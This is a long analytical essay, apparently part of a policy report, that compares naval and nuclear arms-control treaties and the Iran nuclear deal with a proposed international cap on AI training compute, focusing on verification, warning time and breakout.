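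The negotiators made exceptions to the complete halt in battleship construction that Hughes had proposed. Japan refused to scrap its new battleship *Mutsu*, so the United States finished two similar ships and Britain built two new ones. Navy General Board, a naval history site, attributes all five extra ships, including *Mutsu*, to Japan's refusal.

Japan also had to accept 60% of American strength, although its planners thought they needed 70% to win a battle in home waters. Admiral Katō Tomosaburō agreed in return for a freeze on new bases and fortifications across much of the Pacific, including Guam, the Philippines and Hong Kong. The freeze made an American attack on Japan much harder. Hughes thought he was giving up little, because he expected Congress to refuse to fund such bases anyway.

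### Years of warning without inspectors

The treaty provided for no inspections. Each government had to tell the others when it authorised, laid down and completed a replacement ship, and to report the ship's main dimensions. Foreign intelligence services had few people to check these reports. CIMSEC, an American maritime security group, notes that US naval intelligence had shrunk to 42 people by 1920, with "ridiculously small" funds for its attachés abroad.

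This was enough for battleships because they took so long to build. The replacement tables in the British government's copy of the treaty, FCDO (1924), allow three years between laying a keel and completing the ship. Their hulls, some 200 metres long, were also hard to hide in a shipyard.

If Japan had decided in 1925 to match the American total, it would have needed another 210,000 tons, or six ships of the largest permitted size. Even if it had started all six on the same day, they would have taken 36 months to build. If the United States had taken a full year to notice and start six of its own, those would have been ready after 48 months, giving Japan one year of equality. Under the MIRI draft, by contrast, a state with 16,000 hidden chips could exceed the limit a hundredfold in ten weeks.

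### What navies built instead

The treaty counted any new warship above 10,000 tons, or with guns above 8 inches, as a capital ship or a carrier. A navy could build any number of ships within those thresholds, because the treaty left out the limits Hughes had proposed on the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Navies therefore competed in cruisers, the ships that protect and raid trade, and built them up to 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns. Nvidia later did much the same when it designed chips to fit under export limits.

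The 10,000-ton limit was expensive for Britain, which wanted 70 cruisers to guard its trade routes and could not afford that many at that size. At a conference in Geneva in 1927, Britain proposed a second class of 7,500 tons with 6-inch guns, but the conference failed. Naval Gazing (2019), a naval history blog, explains that even with these smaller ships Britain needed at least twice the total tonnage that the Americans had offered.

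The treaty did not limit aircraft. Hughes's plan had left them out because navies could easily adapt commercial types, which made a limit impracticable. The treaty limited carriers but let each country convert two hulls due for scrapping into large ones. Japan rebuilt *Akagi* and *Kaga* this way, and in December 1941 both launched aircraft against Pearl Harbor, where the main targets were battleships of the kind the treaty had regulated.

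Some ships were also heavier than their owners declared. The treaty measured a ship fully equipped for sea but without fuel or reserve water for its boilers, and a foreign attaché could count guns from the quay but couldn't weigh the hull. An earlier Naval Gazing (2018) post calls Japan's *Mogami* class of cruisers the worst breach of the tonnage limit. Japan declared them at 8,500 tons, but they weighed more than 10,000. Japan first armed them with 6.1-inch guns, which made them light cruisers, and fitted 8-inch guns after the treaties had ended. Critics of a compute cap fear a larger version of this, in which owners can quickly upgrade their equipment once the limit no longer applies.

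### The London treaty of 1930

It took the powers eight years to close the cruiser gap. At London in 1930 the three largest navies accepted these limits, as reported by the Peace Economy Project, an American advocacy group:

| | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 18 | 15 | 12 |
| All cruisers, in tons | 323,500 | 339,000 | 208,850 |

Japan obtained the 70% of American tonnage it had sought in most of the smaller classes, and about 65% in cruisers as a whole. Some limits exceeded the countries' existing tonnage, so they allowed further building but ruled out an unlimited race.

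The treaty text on NavWeaps, a naval reference site, also extends the ban on new battleships to the end of 1936. The 1922 tables would have let the United States and Britain each start ten battleships from 1931 through 1936.

### How the limits ended

Many Japanese officers disliked the ratio from the start, and Japan's ambassador in Washington, Hirosi Saito, made their complaint official policy in November 1934. *No Ratios*, a newspaper article in the archive Papers Past, reports that he called the ratio system inappropriate and proposed one upper limit for all navies. According to another report in the archive, he offered to discard half of Japan's fleet if America and Britain accepted the same maximum. Secretary of State Cordell Hull replied that the United States stood for equality of security rather than equality of armaments. America and Britain had to divide their ships between oceans,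 so a Japanese fleet of equal size would have been by far the strongest in the western Pacific, and no single number could have satisfied both the Japanese and American governments.

Ambassador Saito gave formal notice on 29 December 1934 that Japan would end the treaty. His note, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, called it "inadmissible" for the treaty to continue. The Waikato Times (1934) reported great rejoicing in Japan's navy. Abroad there was regret but little alarm. *The Times* of London, quoted in Papers Past's *Naval Treaty*, called the event grave but "universally foreseen", and a telegram published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian noted that Japan had a legal right to give notice.

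No country could leave the treaty before the end of 1936, and a country that wanted to leave had to give two years' notice. One country's notice ended the agreement for all five. But a new battleship took about three years to build, so Saito's notice gave the others roughly five years before Japan could add a battleship begun after the treaty ended. Arms Control Wonk (2012), an arms control blog, says the United States still reacted slowly.

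In 1936 Britain, France and the United States signed a replacement treaty without Japan. It dropped the ratios, kept the 35,000-ton limit on each battleship and required members to exchange their building plans. It also had an escalator clause, which let members build larger ships if a non-member did.

Japan, no longer obliged to report anything, was designing the *Yamato* class in great secrecy. According to a second Navy General Board article, Japanese diplomats hinted at ships of 40,000 tons, but Britain and the United States believed they would be at least 43,000. In 1938 the three members invoked the clause and raised their limit to 45,000 tons, which the United States then used for its *Iowa* class. *Yamato* displaced more than 60,000 tons, so outsiders had spotted the programme but underestimated the ships' size by about a third.

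The clause still let treaty members respond to a rival's secret building with a measured increase, without having to prove a violation or stop exchanging information with each other. This had not been possible under the 1922 treaty. The response was slow, however, and the first *Iowa* did not enter service until February 1943, 14 months after *Yamato*.

### Did the treaties help?

Maurer calls the Washington agreement a truce. It let Japan cut military spending at a time when Katō, the admiral who had championed the naval build-up, said he was at his "wit's end" over the cost. It also removed the immediate reason for an Anglo-American contest that leaders in both countries had thought might end in war.

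The evidence mostly contradicts critics' claim that the treaties made the United States complacent and left it unprepared for the Second World War. For much of the period, Congress paid for fewer ships than the treaties allowed. Arms Control Wonk reports that Henry Stimson, who became Secretary of War in 1940, did not believe the claim either. The critics have a better case about the freeze on Pacific bases. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, says the freeze was meant to create a "zone of peace" but made Japan the dominant power in the region and left Hong Kong exposed.

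The charge that the ratio bred grievance is also strong. EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty*, a reference article, attributes Japan's refusal to renew the treaties to its resentment of second-class status. Yet Japan had done well out of the bargain. Its planners wanted 70% of American tonnage, but in 1921 Hughes asked Japan to scrap proportionally less than that. The seven new ships on his list, including *Mutsu*, came to about 289,000 tons, only 47% of the 618,000 tons of new ships that the United States offered to give up. Japan had planned eight more ships, but Katō knew it could not afford them. Japan would probably have fallen below 60% in an open race, though no treaty would have formally set the lower ratio.

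An unchecked race in the 1920s would have produced much larger fleets. According to *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*, the US Navy's senior advisory board wanted ceilings of 1,000,000 tons each for America and Britain and 600,000 for Japan, the same ratio as in the treaty but nearly twice the tonnage. StrategyPage's *An Overlooked Angle on the Naval Arms Limitation Treaties* argues that Japan would probably have run out of money first and then had to choose between giving up its rank as a naval power and going to war.

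Even without a treaty, some of the planned ships would probably never have been finished. The American, British and Japanese economies were in recession, Congress had turned against the US building programme, and British newspapers were attacking battleships as a waste of money. But each government would have had to cut its programme without knowing whether its rivals would do the same, and Harding privately said that the United States would race if the others refused a deal.

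The treaties probably restrained battleship building for more than a decade, with little sacrifice. They could not settle the conflict over China, where Japan's army seized Manchuria in 1931, or protect the Japanese politicians who favoured restraint. In February 1936 rebel soldiers murdered Takahashi Korekiyo, who had welcomed the treaty as prime minister and later resisted higher military spending as finance minister. According to EBSCO's article, the arms race after the treaties lapsed helped to trigger the war. By 1941 American yards were building far more than Japan could match, so Japan's leaders had reason to think their position would only get worse, which is when a preventive attack looks most attractive.

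### Ships, chips and the four questions

The gain from moving first was small as long as the competition was about building. A country that cheated would have had a few more battleships for a year or so, and its rivals would still have had large fleets. The gain was greater in a war, because the base freeze left Japan's neighbours weakly defended. Nobody knows whether a few months' lead in AI would be worth more than a few extra battleships, and Fearon's doubts about nuclear powers suggest it might not be.

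The comparison with chips is weakest on warning time. A naval power had to give two years' notice before leaving the treaty and then needed three years to build ships, which gave its rivals 60 months of warning. For an AI agreement, the four months' notice that Finke recommends and the 4 to 12 months that the fastest large data centres take to build would add up to 8 to 16 months. A government that already had the chips would need no construction, and most proposals for a compute cap would leave the chips running, whereas the naval powers destroyed their surplus ships.

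Governments could see each other's shipyards, but they misjudged the weight of the ships being built there. Such errors mattered less for ships than they would for AI, because a ton of battleship had roughly the same military value in 1936 as in 1922. Under the treaty, each ship was expected to serve for 20 years. A fixed FLOP limit, by contrast, allows more capable AI every year as algorithms improve. Chips are also more like the aircraft that Hughes left out than the battleships he limited, since the same hardware serves civilian and military users.

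The 1922 treaty had no penalties for a breach and provided only for a conference at which the powers could reconsider its terms. The overweight cruisers led to no confrontation, and the powers could tolerate them because a few heavy cruisers did not change the balance between fleets. A compute cap could include an escalator clause like the one in the 1936 treaty, so that a government that suspected a training run above the cap could respond without ending the agreement. The 1936 treaty's members took until 1938 to use their clause, though, and one for AI would have to work within weeks.

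A limit on the size of each training run would avoid Japan's grievance, because it would apply equally to everyone, as Saito wanted. A limit on total chips is harder to make acceptable. If negotiators started from existing stocks, as Hughes started from existing fleets, they would write America's lead into the treaty. Plan A does this with its protected reserves, where the United States would hold ten chips for every one of China's, a much wider gap than the five-to-three ratio Japan came to resent.

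## Nuclear treaties under stress, from the ABM withdrawal to the end of New START

Unlike the naval treaties, which limited ships that took three years to build, the nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow limited weapons that could destroy either country in half an hour. They applied in some form for most of the period from 1972 to February 2026. During that period, Moscow broke one treaty by its own admission, Washington withdrew from two, and Russia suspended its participation in the last one, New START, which later expired during a war, but none of these events led either country to attack the other.

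### The bargain of 1972

By the late 1960s both superpowers were developing missiles that could shoot down incoming warheads. Such a defence can make a first strike more attractive, because it is more effective against a weakened retaliation than against a full attack. Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads and one side builds 100 interceptors, each with an 80% chance of hitting its target. If the other side attacks with everything, the interceptors stop about 80 warheads and about 920 arrive. But if the side with the interceptors strikes first and destroys 90% of its rival's force, only 100 warheads are left to retaliate, and about 20 arrive.

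The rival would respond by building more missiles. To be sure that 100 warheads still arrived after losing 90% of its force, it would need 1,800 of them instead of 1,000.

President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements in Moscow in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country two defended sites with 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site. An interim agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. The limit on defences made the freeze acceptable, because neither side needed more missiles to be sure it could retaliate. But the freeze counted launchers, not warheads, so both countries fitted several warheads to each missile and their arsenals kept growing within the limit.

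Neither agreement provided for inspectors. Each government relied on its own satellites and radars, promised not to interfere with the other's, and took complaints to a joint commission.

### A radar in the wrong place

A large radar deep inside a country could guide interceptors as well as warn of an attack. The ABM Treaty therefore allowed new warning radars only on a country's edges, facing outwards. In 1983 American satellites photographed a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and facing north-east across Soviet territory. Moscow claimed it was for tracking satellites, which the treaty permitted. The Reagan administration called the radar a violation.

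In 1987 the Soviet government let three members of the US Congress visit the unfinished radar station, and it stopped construction later that year. The United States refused to conclude a treaty on long-range weapons while the radar stood. In September 1989 the Soviet government agreed to dismantle it without conditions, and a month later Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted to the Soviet parliament that the radar had violated the ABM Treaty.

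The dispute lasted six years, and the United States could safely wait because one radar could not defend the Soviet Union. A national defence would also have needed many more radars and probably thousands of interceptors, which satellites would have seen. Unlike the radar, a hidden data centre could be built quickly, escape detection and be useful on its own.

### The American withdrawal

President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001 that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, and the withdrawal took effect six months later. The treaty allowed withdrawal if "extraordinary events" had jeopardized a country's supreme interests. Bush did not accuse Russia of cheating. In a public statement that Finke quotes, he said the treaty hindered defences against terrorists and "rogue-state missile attacks".

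The day after the ABM Treaty ended, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a 1993 agreement that had never come into force. Russia's parliament had approved START II on condition that the ABM Treaty survived. The agreement would have banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead. Such missiles are bad for crisis stability because an attacker can use one or two warheads to destroy a missile carrying ten, which gives the missile's owner a reason to fire it early.

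President Putin called the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty a mistake but said that it did not threaten Russia's security. Three weeks before the withdrawal took effect, he and President Bush signed the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty, which limited each country to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed long-range warheads by the end of 2012. An earlier treaty, START, had allowed 6,000. The new treaty did not provide for inspections, so both governments relied on START's until that treaty expired in December 2009. The next 14 months, in which neither country had the right to inspect the other, passed without major incident.

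The immediate race in offensive weapons that some people had expected did not happen, but Russia did respond eventually. In March 2018 Putin presented a group of new weapons as an answer to the American withdrawal. They included a heavy missile that could approach over the South Pole, a glider that manoeuvres on the way to its target, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo. Some of this work had begun in Soviet times, and the designers may have had other reasons for pursuing it. But every weapon on the list is a way around missile defences, which fits Putin's explanation.

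The United States has deployed 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, fewer than half the number the ABM Treaty allowed at a single site, although the treaty would have forbidden using them to defend the whole country. Russian planners had to consider what Washington might build next, because no agreement limited American missile defenses any longer. President Trump's Golden Dome, a planned missile shield with weapons in space, gives Russian planners more reason to worry than the 44 interceptors did.

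### The end of the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 of them. The right to inspect ended in 2001. According to American officials, Russia began testing a forbidden cruise missile in the late 2000s. The United States publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty in 2014 and withdrew in August 2019. Russia maintained that the missile's range was just under 500 kilometres.

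Within three weeks of leaving the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States tested a missile that the treaty would have banned. Russia promised not to deploy such missiles first. In November 2024 it fired one, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, after warning the United States about half an hour beforehand through a channel the two governments keep open to reduce the risk of nuclear war. Russia dropped its promise in August 2025.

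### What New START let each side see

Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed New START in 2010. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers including those not deployed. Both countries met these limits by the February 2018 deadline, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022).

New START's negotiators chose counting rules that were easy to check over more accurate ones. Each bomber counted as one warhead, although an American B-52 can carry 20 nuclear cruise missiles. The treaty also did not limit stored warheads, and each country has far more of them than it would need to exceed the limit on deployed warheads. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* explains that the limit on launchers not in use was meant to prevent either side from quickly expanding its deployed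 force.

The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) describes what each side learned about the other's nuclear forces. Twice a year the governments exchanged their force totals and the number of warheads at each missile and submarine base. They also had to notify each other when a missile went into or out of service. Each could carry out 18 inspections a year, up to ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. At those bases, the hosts declared how many warheads were on each missile, and the inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads. By February 2023 the two countries had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,449 notifications.

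A simple calculation shows what ten checks a year can do. Suppose Russia had 450 deployed missiles and put one extra warhead on every tenth one. That would be 45 extra warheads, or about 3% of the limit. If inspectors chose ten missiles at random over a year, their chance of finding at least one with an extra warhead would be

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

Satellites can count silos, submarines and bombers, but they can't see how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone. Inspectors can check this on site. If Russia put an extra warhead on every missile, the first inspection would reveal it, and even small-scale cheating would risk detection.

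### How the inspections stopped

Both governments paused inspections in March 2020 because of the coronavirus. The treaty's joint commission met for the last time in October 2021, according to PBS's *U.S. accuses Russia of endangering nuclear arms treaty by denying inspections*. So when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, no inspector had visited a base for almost two years. But the two governments kept exchanging data. *U.S., Russia Adhering to New Start Despite War* (Bugos, 2022) reports that each sent the other its figures on 1 March, a few days after the invasion, and quotes the nuclear analyst Hans Kristensen calling this "nothing short of amazing".

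The United States asked to resume inspections in August 2022, and Russia refused. Russia complained that sanctions and travel restrictions would stop its own inspectors from reaching the United States. The State Department replied that the sanctions were "fully compatible" with the treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Conditions Talks on New START Inspections*.

Putin announced on 21 February 2023 that Russia was suspending New START. He said Russia could not let Americans into its nuclear sites while the United States and its allies openly sought its defeat in Ukraine. Two months earlier, Ukrainian drones had struck Engels, a base for Russian nuclear bombers, and Putin accused the West of helping with such attacks. Transparency and security were in unusually direct conflict, because the places inspectors would have visited had become targets.

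New START let either side withdraw on three months' notice but had no provision for suspension. Russia suspended it anyway. It refused inspections and stopped sending data and notifications, but promised to keep to the numerical limits. Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov called the promise "nothing more than a gesture of goodwill", the Arms Control Association reported.

### The American response

The United States declared the suspension invalid and proposed an emergency meeting of the joint commission, which Russia refused. The United States then withheld its own data and, on 1 June 2023, stopped sending notifications about its missiles and launchers. It described these measures as reversible and continued to observe the treaty's limits. The Arms Control Association's *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal* adds that the United States still gave Russia advance notice of missile launches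 and major nuclear exercises, as separate agreements required.

Washington's response is a real example of the graduated response that some people recommend for a compute cap. Each time Russia stopped performing a treaty duty, Washington stopped performing the same one, but it kept the limits it valued most. This penalty left both sides less informed when lack of information was the main danger. American officials seem to have recognized this, because they voluntarily published their totals. HSToday's *U.S. Releases Nuclear Weapons Data, Urges Russia to Reciprocate* lists 1,419 deployed warheads, 131 below the limit.

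Russia had much less room. In its last declaration, in September 2022, it reported 1,549 warheads, one fewer than the limit. Each of its newer missile submarines carries 16 missiles, so with four warheads per missile, one boat returning from a long refit would add 64 warheads. If it came back a month before another went in for refit, Russia would be about 4% over the limit for that month.

American officials could no longer rule out that Russia had exceeded New START's limits. The State Department concluded that Russia was probably close to the limit for much of 2024 and might have exceeded it by a small number at times. It had "high confidence" that Russia had not exceeded it on a large scale and judged that the violations did not threaten American security. In December 2024 Russia repeated its promise to respect the limits but would not discuss American doubts or provide information that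 might settle them.

Some Republicans in Congress drew a harsher conclusion. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2026) wrote to the Secretary of State that Russia had "repeatedly and blatantly violated the treaty" while the treaty constrained the United States. The accusation against Russia is fair on inspections and data. The claim that the treaty constrained the United States is harder to reconcile with an American force that stayed well below the warhead limit, although it had reached the limit of 800 launchers.

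### After the expiry

In September 2025 Putin offered to respect New START's limits, without verification, for a year after the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Trump first said that this sounded like a good idea, but in January 2026 he told *The New York Times* that "if it expires, it expires", according to a fact sheet from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American research group.

The same day, the two countries agreed to restore high-level military contacts, which had stopped in 2021 (*A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, but an American official denied knowing of any "gentlemen's agreement", according to the Antiwar.com article *State Department Official*. Lavrov said Russia would keep to the old limits as long as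 the United States did.

The United States objected mostly to what New START left out. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) quotes Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, calling a treaty with only one other nuclear power "simply inappropriate in 2026 and going forward". He wanted the next agreement to include China and to cover Russia's short-range weapons. Russia says a wider agreement should also include Britain and France. China refuses to take part because its arsenal is much smaller. Reuters' *'New Start' nuclear treaty expires, removing key constraints on Russia and US* gives China about 600 warheads and Russia and the United States around 4,000 each. Two rivals that capped their AI programmes could face the same difficulty if a third country started to catch up.

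Diplomacy has achieved little since. In August 2026, the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Washington was still declining to talk. Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen in November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that they set no timetable and announced no negotiations on arms limits.

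The Federation of American Scientists estimates how many warheads each side could add to its existing missiles and bombers. The times are for American forces.

| | United States | Russia | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers | Up to 800 | Hundreds | Days or weeks |
| Submarine missiles | 400 to 500 | 200 to 300 | Many months |
| Land-based missiles | Up to 400 | About 400 | Months to several years |

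If the United States and Russia deployed every warhead they could, their deployed arsenals might almost double. The Federation of American Scientists thinks this very unlikely and expects smaller, gradual increases. Outsiders will have trouble telling whether the arsenals are growing, because the data that would have shown an increase stopped in 2023.

The United States disabled four missile tubes on each of its ballistic missile submarines to get below the treaty's launcher limit. Russia complained for years about how the United States carried out such conversions. In July 2025 Congress provided $62 million for work on reopening the tubes from March 2026. Russian officials can now say their complaints were justified, and negotiators of a compute cap should expect similar complaints about chips that a government has switched off but not destroyed.

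### What each rupture changed

| Event | Forces | Knowledge of the other side | Behaviour in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States leaves the ABM Treaty, 2002 | Warhead numbers kept falling, but Russia later built weapons to evade defences | Little change until START expired in 2009 | No visible effect |
| The INF Treaty ends, 2019 | Both sides tested missiles that it had banned | Little change, since inspections had ended in 2001 | Less warning wherever such missiles are in range |
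| Russia suspends New START, 2023 | No large increase, in the American assessment | No more inspections, data or treaty notifications | Launch notices continued |
| New START expires, 2026 | Each side could add hundreds of warheads | No joint commission or shared counting rules | Military contacts resumed |

Nuclear forces changed slowly each time a treaty came under stress, because governments plan missiles and submarines decades ahead, and the United States and Russia had both built their plans around New START's limits. Each could have loaded hundreds of stored warheads much sooner, but American officials detected no large Russian increase while the treaty lasted. The two countries lost knowledge of each other's forces much faster, within weeks of Putin's announcement.

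The last column is mostly guesswork. Karim Haggag, who directs the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, told Reuters that without transparency, relations between nuclear powers would probably be "more crisis prone". No direct confrontation between American and Russian forces has tested his claim since the treaty expired. The best evidence for it comes from October 2022, when American officials were seriously worried that Russia might use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine. Russia held its yearly nuclear exercise that month and notified Washington in advance, as New START required, so American officials could treat the missile launches as routine.

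### Do limits outlast inspections?

New START suggests that arms limits can hold without inspections. Inspections stopped almost six years before the treaty expired, and the data exchange stopped three years before, yet the American government never found a large breach. The ABM Treaty lasted 30 years without any inspectors.

The support is weaker than it looks, because the loss of inspections also removed the means of checking the claim. American officials could say only that any excess over the warhead limit in 2024 was small. They relied on satellite images of silos and submarines and on comparisons with years of earlier inspections, which were becoming outdated. *New START's Uncertain Future*, a Deep Cuts paper by a group of arms control specialists, warned that each side's confidence in the warhead limit would fade over time without notifications and visits.

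The INF Treaty is a counterexample, since the missile tests that Washington complained of came several years after the treaty's inspections had ended. Inspectors might not have found the tests anyway, because they visited declared bases and factories, and Russia developed the missile elsewhere. But a limit can remain formally in force for a decade after one side has stopped observing it, as this one did.

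New START's limits probably survived because neither government badly wanted to exceed them. Limits on AI would lack this protection, because companies in both countries are trying to train larger models as quickly as they can, and a cap would hold them back immediately. Inspection records would also go out of date sooner, because missile silos stay in place for 50 years, while a country can install a new generation of chips every year or two.

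### Do treaties fail when they are most needed?

The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that rivals hostile enough to need arms control are too hostile to agree on it, and that countries friendly enough to agree don't need it. The Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty fits his description well. Bush and Putin signed it when relations were good, and it was only a few hundred words long, with no provision for inspections. The collapse of New START's inspections fits too. Russia refused them during its worst conflict with the West in decades, and the treaty's joint commission, which existed to settle disputes, did not meet during the war in Ukraine.

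In other cases, arms control did not follow the state of relations between the two powers. Nixon ordered the mining of North Vietnam's harbours two weeks before he flew to Moscow to sign the 1972 agreements, and the Soviet government still received him, although North Vietnam was its ally. Russia kept up the data exchange and the notifications for the first year of the war in Ukraine, including October 2022, when they were most useful. The United States left the ABM Treaty when its relations with Russia were unusually warm, because it thought it no longer needed the agreement.

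New START broke down in stages. Inspections of military bases ended first, and the exchange of data ended a year into the war in Ukraine. The numerical limits lasted until the treaty expired, and notice of missile launches continued under a separate agreement. Each government could respect the limits and send launch notices without admitting inspectors, and launch notices also protect the sender from a mistaken response. A compute cap that relies on inspectors inside data centres would depend on the kind of access that ended first under New START. Negotiators could put notices of large training runs, modelled on launch notices, in a separate agreement so that they would continue if the cap were suspended.

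American negotiators used to try to keep nuclear talks separate from other disputes, but this is getting harder. Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, has said that a dialogue on nuclear stability now requires far-reaching changes in American policy towards Russia as a whole. China suspended its nuclear talks with the United States in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan, so it could easily suspend AI inspections during a crisis over the island.

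### Why a few extra warheads did not matter

In 1988 Paul Nitze, a veteran American negotiator, told the Senate that verification was good enough if the United States could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side any benefit. This is the timing condition from the first section, except that it excludes small violations.

A violation of New START had to be enormous to change the military balance. An American missile submarine carries about 20 missiles with four or five warheads each, so five submarines at sea carry 400 to 500. If Russia secretly added 500 warheads to its own force, it would still not know where those submarines were, and the United States could use them to destroy Russian cities. The extra warheads might threaten more bases on land, but they would not bring Russia closer to a safe first strike.

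This is why the treaty could tolerate a very fast breakout in the ordinary sense. Either country could have loaded hundreds of weapons onto its bombers within weeks, but no number of them would have given it a decisive advantage. The other country therefore had practically unlimited time to detect a breakout, decide what to do and respond, and officials could leave a doubt about a few dozen warheads unresolved for years.

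An AI programme differs from a nuclear arsenal because a more capable model may speed up the research that leads to its successor, whereas a country's 1,600th warhead does not help it build the next hundred. Even so, if Fearon is right about nuclear deterrence, a breach of a compute cap would be less dangerous than it looks, for the same reason that a breach of New START was.

A government unsure whether its rival was complying with a compute cap would have little time to find out. American officials were unsure for more than two years whether Russia had slightly exceeded its treaty limit, and they judged that this did not make the United States less safe. At the chip speeds in the MIRI draft, a government that took three months to establish whether its rival had 16,000 hidden chips would find out only after the training run had finished.

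## The Iran nuclear deal, a limit designed around breakout time

A country's first bomb matters much more than a few dozen extra warheads did between two countries that already had thousands. In 2015 the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China negotiated limits on Iran's nuclear programme in the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), usually called the Iran nuclear deal. They based the limits on how long Iran would need to make the material for one bomb. Ten years later, Israel and the United States bombed the plants that the deal had limited.

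### How the limits added up to a year

Natural uranium contains less than 1% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges raise that share by spinning uranium gas. Most power reactors need uranium enriched to less than 5%, and nuclear weapons need about 90%. In the talks with Iran, breakout time had a narrow meaning, the time it would take to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Roughly,

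breakout time = enrichment work left to do / speed of the centrifuges

A large stockpile, or one already enriched to a high level, leaves less work to produce weapons-grade uranium. The early stages take most of the effort, so uranium at 20% has already had about 90% of the work that weapons-grade uranium needs, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020). The negotiators limited the stockpile, the enrichment level and the centrifuges together. The figures for the deal are from the White House's *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (April 2015).

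| | Before the limits | Under the deal | Lasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-enriched uranium | About 10,000 kg | 300 kg | 15 years |
| Highest enrichment level | 20%, until an interim deal in 2013 | 3.67% | 15 years |
| Centrifuges | About 19,000 installed, more than 10,000 running | 6,104 installed, 5,060 running, all of the oldest type | 10 years |
| Breakout time | 2 to 3 months | At least 1 year | 10 years |

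Halving the number of running centrifuges would have lengthened Iran's breakout time only from two or three months to four to six. To reach a year, the deal also had to shrink the stockpile. Iran had held enough low-enriched uranium to make about half a dozen bombs after further enrichment, but the 300 kg allowed under the deal was far too little for one.

The deal's limits were designed around a one-year breakout time. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2023) notes, however, that the agreement "does not explicitly mandate such a timeline". Inspectors could weigh uranium and count centrifuges, but they could not inspect breakout time directly.

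The estimate also covered only the plants that Iran had declared, although American officials thought Iran was more likely to make bomb material in a secret one. To address that danger, the deal called for inspectors to monitor uranium mills for 25 years and the production of centrifuge parts for 20, so a secret plant would also have needed its own secret supply of uranium and centrifuges. Iran also had to let inspectors investigate suspicious sites anywhere in the country.

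The limits on centrifuges and the stockpile would begin to expire in January 2026. USIP's *Iran's Nuclear Program* projected that breakout time would fall to days or weeks after the fifteenth year if Iran expanded enrichment as it planned. Critics therefore objected that the deal postponed a short breakout time instead of preventing one.

### What the year was for

Chin and Lincy (2015), in *What Does a One Year "Breakout" Really Mean?*, trace the one-year target to Gary Samore, President Obama's former adviser on weapons of mass destruction. Samore said in January 2014 that a year's notice would give "more than enough time to destroy the facility". Secretary of State John Kerry later spoke only of an opportunity to respond. The usual assumption was that inspectors would detect a violation and governments would impose sanctions, with enough time left for an attack if the sanctions failed.

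Chin and Lincy thought the deal depended on the threat of force because new sanctions could not work within a year. Senator Robert Menendez raised the same worry at a hearing of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2014). In an article reprinted as Derasat's *The Iran Time Bomb*, former CIA director Michael Hayden and two co-authors doubted that a year would be enough for any response, because officials would first have to validate the evidence of a violation.

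Crisis Group's *Missing the point on Iran’s nuclear breakout time* (2015) argued almost the opposite, that the length of breakout time hardly mattered. Inspectors would quickly notice a dash for a bomb, and American aircraft in the Persian Gulf could attack within days, so 6 months would serve as well as 24. This is true if bombing is the only planned response, but a longer warning also leaves time for inspections and talks.

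The deal did prepare one response in advance. If a participant complained of serious non-performance, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Russia and China could not veto this "snapback", because it required no vote. The MIRI draft has no such mechanism for its two main members.

### From a year to a week

Iran carried out its side of the deal. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, reports that by January 2016 Iran had eliminated 98% of its uranium stockpile and removed more than 13,000 centrifuges. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, then monitored the limits with the full access the deal gave them.

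President Trump withdrew from the nuclear deal on 8 May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran kept to the limits for another year. From 8 May 2019 it openly broke them in steps, telling the IAEA about each one beforehand. Iranian officials said they would reverse the steps if the other parties delivered the promised relief from sanctions. The breaches shortened Iran's breakout time, and the Arms Control Association judged that Iran had calibrated them to create leverage.

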